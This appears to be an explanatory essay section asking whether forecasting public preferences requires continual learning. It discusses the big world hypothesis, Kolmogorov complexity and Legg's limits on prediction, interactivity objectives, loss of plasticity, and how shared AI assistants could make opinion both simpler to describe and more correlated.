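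### A world larger than the agent

Javed stated the hypothesis more exactly in a 2023 talk, summarised by Amii, an AI institute in Alberta. In this version, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent cannot represent the best way to act even with infinite data. For a forecaster, some learning error would then remain however many answers it collected, because the model has too little capacity.

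A model that is too small may also need updating when nobody changes their mind. Suppose a model can store only one number for public support for government spending, while 80% of people support more spending on health and 40% support more on defence. The best number is 80% while survey questions are about health, but 40% once they switch to defence. This is pure covariate shift, and a model with room for both numbers wouldn't need to change. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton gives this as the ultimate reason for continual learning, because an agent has to keep fitting its approximation to the part of the world it is in.

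Few dispute that the world is too complex for any agent inside it to model completely, but forecasting a survey answer does not require a complete model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that an agent contained in its environment cannot store even one accurate and detailed model of that environment. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that a complete model would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself.

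### Computing power on both sides

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that handle new tasks without further training, describes Javed and Sutton's two reasons for expecting the world to remain more complex than models of it. With more computing power, sensors can record the world in finer detail, and finer data are harder to simulate. People can also deploy more complex agents, which a simulation of the world must then include. A simulation of a Go game against a beginner can treat the beginner's moves as roughly random, but simulating a game against AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, requires a full model of how AlphaZero chooses its moves.

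The argument about sensors is weak for preferences. A national percentage rounded to a whole number has 101 possible values, so seven bits are enough to record it, however detailed the cameras become. Finer records can make learning harder by adding many irrelevant features, but they can also reveal causes that were absent from older data.

The argument about agents is stronger, because people's preferences depend on other people and increasingly on AI systems. How much harder forecasting becomes still depends on what is being forecast. Predicting AlphaZero's next move takes a very strong player, but anyone can predict that it will beat a beginner. Similarly, a forecaster may be unable to predict which arguments an AI system will put to voters, but still predict the result well if most voters have already decided.

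Both arguments also show only that the world grows, which doesn't mean it grows faster than models do. Suppose a population contains N agents with capacity A each, and the forecaster has capacity C. The population's total capacity is then

N × A / C

times the forecaster's. If better computers double both A and C, this ratio stays the same. It rises only if there are more agents or if their capacity grows faster than the forecaster's. Interactions could grow faster than either, since 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs and 2,000 agents form almost two million. But most pairs of people never meet, and their preferences may depend on only a few of their contacts.

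Past failures suggest that forecasters currently have more to gain from better information than from larger models. Complex models predicted individual life outcomes little better than simple ones, and a larger model trained on the same data would probably have missed the Project Implicit reversal too. These cases don't refute the hypothesis, because the unobserved causes of such a reversal are part of what makes the world big.

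### Kolmogorov complexity

Whether a more complex world is harder to predict depends on what "complex" means. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence ω is the length of the shortest program that generates it:

K(ω) = min { |q| : U(q) = ω }.

Here q is a program, |q| is its length in bits, and U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than that would print it. Choosing a different universal computer changes K by at most a constant, since each can simulate the other. No algorithm can calculate K for every sequence.

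A sequence can be very complex and still easy to predict. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg gives the example of a sequence that starts with a long random string and continues with zeros forever. Its complexity can be as high as one likes, but a program that always predicts 0 makes no more errors once the random part is over. A long random string that keeps repeating is just as easy to learn. So forecasts need not get worse even if the world's complexity doubles.

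### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

Legg considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next symbol. A program has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making errors, and it may use unlimited data, memory and computing time to get there. Even so, no program can learn every sequence that a computer can generate. For any predictor p, the rule

x_{n+1} = 1 − p(x₁, …, x_n)

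runs p on the sequence so far and then writes the opposite of its prediction. Applied to a persistence forecast that starts with 0, the rule gives:

| Sequence so far | Prediction | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

Persistence is wrong every time, although the sequence just alternates. A program that always predicts a switch would get this sequence right but fail on one that never changes. A predictor that guesses randomly does no better than chance, because the rule can estimate how likely the predictor is to choose each symbol and write the less likely one.

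The program that generates the defeating sequence consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p:

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is a constant. Now suppose that p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. The sequence that defeats it must then have a complexity above n, which means that p itself has a complexity of at least about n. Legg also proves that there are single sequences with a complexity of about n that no predictor much simpler than n can learn.

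The theorem does not show that the world can grow more complex faster than predictors can. Legg proves that for every n, some predictor with a complexity only slightly above n can learn all sequences of complexity up to n. If the world became 1,000 bits more complex, the predictor would need to grow by only about 1,000 bits, at least while computing time is unlimited.

### Why people need not be the worst case

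The defeating sequence exists because something runs the predictor and does the opposite of what it predicts. Most people don't know what a forecaster predicts they will do, and few would try to prove it wrong.

The sequences that are hardest to learn are also practically impossible to generate. Legg shows that one short program can learn any sequence whose first n symbols can be computed in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough n. For n = 300, that limit is about 10^90 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If a computer could simulate human behaviour at all, the simulation would surely stay below this limit, so the program could learn the behaviour.

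This is of little help to a forecaster, because no computer could run Legg's short program. To predict the answer after the first 100, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, about 6 × 10^60 steps in total. It can also make any number of errors before it settles on the right program. The short program therefore makes prediction look easier than it is. The theorem overstates the difficulty of predicting human behaviour, because it covers sequences that no brain could produce. Legg concludes that a useful theory would have to restrict both the predictors and the processes they predict.

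### Predictors that nobody can prove to be powerful

Legg also shows that mathematicians cannot identify the most powerful predictors by proof. Suppose a program searches through all possible proofs in some formal system until it finds one that a particular predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then prints that predictor. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus roughly log₂ n bits to specify n. Because the program is a description of the predictor it prints, the predictor can't be much more complex than the program. But the theorem requires the predictor's complexity to be at least about n, which is more than the program's length once n is large enough. Beyond that point, no such proof exists, even though such predictors do. Legg estimates that the limit begins at an n of around 1,000.

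Researchers can still build powerful predictors and test them, and Legg expects work on very general ones to become mainly experimental. The result also allows proofs that assume more about the world, such as the drift bound, which assumes that preferences change slowly. The practical problem for a preference forecast is testing it, because a temporal holdout covers only the changes that happened during the test period.

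### Agents inside their environment

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the big world hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Other researchers had limited an agent's memory or computation, but Lewandowski and colleagues object that such limits are arbitrary and reduce the benefit of building larger agents. They instead place the agent inside an environment that is itself an unlimited computer, so the environment is always bigger than the agent, however large the agent is.

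Their example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours, yet the grid can run any program, including one that acts as an agent. Predicting a cell's exact colour k steps ahead can require the colours of (2k + 1)² cells, which is 9 for one step, 25 for two and 40,401 for a hundred. The further ahead an exact forecast is, the more of the surroundings it depends on, while the agent occupies a fixed number of cells.

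The agent's goal is "interactivity", which the researchers define as

I = K(future) − K(future | past).

Here "future" means the agent's inputs and outputs over a given number of coming steps, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that generates them when given the past. If the future takes 800 bits to describe without the past and 300 bits with it, the score is 500. An agent scores about zero if it always does the same thing, because its future is simple, or if it acts at random, because its past doesn't help predict its future. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its score, and that a larger agent can always achieve a higher one.

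Since nobody can compute K in general, they also define a version based on prediction errors. A predictor learns to forecast the agent's behaviour. One copy of it is frozen while another keeps learning, and the score is

Σ (error of the frozen copy)² − (error of the learning copy)².

To score well, the agent must behave in ways that the frozen copy predicts wrongly but the learning copy predicts correctly. An agent that stops learning therefore does worse than it could. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies make the same errors and the score is zero. If the agent's way of choosing actions stops changing, the predictor can learn the fixed rule behind its behaviour, after which further learning brings no gain.

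This conclusion is largely built into the objective, which rewards the gain from continued learning. The proof shows that some problems require continual learning at any capacity, but not that preference forecasting is one of them, since a forecaster scored on accuracy could stop learning if people stopped changing. In the version based on K, even an agent that endlessly repeats a long random string would score highly, because the string is complex and the past contains it. The agent would have to keep track of its place in the string, and any such change in its internal state counts as learning in the proof.

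### Linear and nonlinear networks

In the experiment, the agent observed only its own previous actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network with up to four layers chose the actions. Every layer was linear in some runs, while in others the network applied ReLU between layers, which sets negative values to zero and lets the network represent nonlinear patterns.

The linear networks sustained their interactivity. Their actions followed a changing wave that a fixed linear predictor could track only briefly. The ReLU networks' scores collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure. More width helped the linear networks slightly, and more depth helped them a lot, even though a stack of linear layers can represent only linear functions at any depth. Lewandowski and colleagues attribute the gain from depth to the network's ability to change its function more quickly. A model's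 ability to follow changing preferences may likewise depend on how fast it can adapt as well as on the range of patterns it can represent.

The contrast may not hold for other networks or training methods. Each training step passed errors back through ten planned actions, so a four-layer network behaved like one with 40 layers. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting instability could partly explain why the ReLU networks failed. The predictor was also linear in every run, which may have favoured linear behaviour.

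### Loss of plasticity

The researchers link the collapse to loss of plasticity, in which continued training reduces a network's ability to learn anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., *Nature*, 2024) describes the problem. Loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what a network learned earlier. A preference model that loses plasticity would learn less from each answer, so it could fall behind even if drift, complexity and the supply of new answers all stayed the same.

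Dohare, Sutton and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small share of the network's least-used units to new random values so that some units are always ready to learn. Lewandowski and colleagues point to spectral regularisation, a later method that controls how strongly each layer can amplify its inputs. A developer could avoid the problem by training a fresh network on recent data, but would have to pay for training from scratch each time.

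Sutton is confident that such problems can be solved. According to Sequoia Capital's introduction to the interview, he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually, so they have a commercial interest in the claim. In his proposed design, described in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every component learns continually and each weight has its own learning speed, which the system also learns. A preference model with a design like this could in principle update its estimate of opinion on a new technology every week while leaving its estimates of stable values almost unchanged.

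### Reasons to expect a smaller world

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They observed that vision and language models represent their inputs in increasingly similar ways as the models grow. They argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality because fewer functions can solve many tasks than can solve one, larger models are more likely to find the best solution, and deep networks are biased towards simple functions. If they are right, larger models will get closer to the rules that generate the data. The thesis lets the reader choose between the hypotheses, but it predicts that the world will remain big in the short run and probably become smaller in the long run.

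Convergence doesn't guarantee accuracy, because similar models can make the same errors. For example, six language models all understated large changes in attitudes across 72 countries. An accurate model of the present also doesn't include the future events that will change people's minds.

The better argument for preferences is that forecasters can ignore most of the world's detail. The Inglehart–Welzel map summarises much of the difference between national cultures with two numbers per country. A forecast based on cohort replacement needs only the size of each generation and the share of it that holds a given view. Such summaries leave out individual histories, but they remain useful as long as the underlying relations hold.

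Chance events in separate lives also largely cancel out in an average, as with the school grades, but even a weak correlation between people limits this. Suppose the unpredictable part of each person's opinion has a standard deviation of σ, and any two people's unpredictable parts have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average over N people is then

σ² × ((1 − ρ)/N + ρ).

With a million people and no correlation, the average has a standard deviation of 0.001σ. With a correlation of only 0.01, it is 0.1σ, the same as for 100 independent people, and adding more people would hardly reduce it. The average of a more complex population can therefore be predictable if its members vary independently, but even a slight correlation between them makes it much harder to predict.

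Continual correction can also make up for a model that is too simple. In the Sequoia Capital interview, a host pointed out that newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers must have corrected those simulators repeatedly after comparing them with real roads. He wants agents to make such corrections themselves. Someone who forecasts opinion ten years ahead gets no such corrections for the years in between. More computing power can enlarge the model, but it doesn't increase the number of people who can answer questions about what they want.

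### When people use AI as capable as the forecaster

A population with access to equally capable AI would be closer to Legg's worst case. Someone whose AI system could run the forecaster on the same data could see what it predicts they will do and then do the opposite. Like Legg's rule, this takes little more than a copy of the predictor. Simulating the person's AI system in full would not solve this, because it leads to the same problem as a complete self-model. The system would be running the forecaster, which would be simulating the system, and so on.

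People would need a reason to defy a forecast, though, and access to the forecaster and its data. Even if 2% of people always did the opposite of what the forecaster expected, they would directly move national support for a policy at most 2 points from the forecast. A few people could have a larger effect if they influence others. For example, a political campaign that foresees its defeat can change its message to millions of voters.

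AI could also make the population simpler to describe, because many people would use copies of the same system. Suppose a million people use an assistant with a trillion parameters of 8 bits each, and each person's history with it takes a million bits. Storing a separate copy for everyone would take 8 × 10^18 bits. Storing one copy plus all the histories would take 9 × 10^12 bits, about a millionth as much. Total computing power can therefore grow much faster than the world's Kolmogorov complexity.

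Running the assistant for a million people would still take a million times as much computation as running it for one. But a forecaster who only needs the average could simulate a sample. With 1,000 people and support near 50%, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, however large the population. This assumes the simulations are accurate, but language models have tended to exaggerate how much group membership determines opinion.

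Shared assistants would also make changes in people's opinions more correlated. If a new version presents an issue differently, it could shift the opinions of all its users at once, and the average with them. A forecaster who could run the new version might anticipate this, but the assistants people will be using in ten years don't exist yet. Javed and Sutton's argument about more complex agents is most convincing here, because the forecaster would have to predict what future developers will build as well as how people will respond.

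Researchers could test part of this now by asking survey respondents which AI assistant they use. If the answers from one assistant's users shifted together after a new version was released, and other respondents' answers did not, the shared assistant would be a plausible cause.
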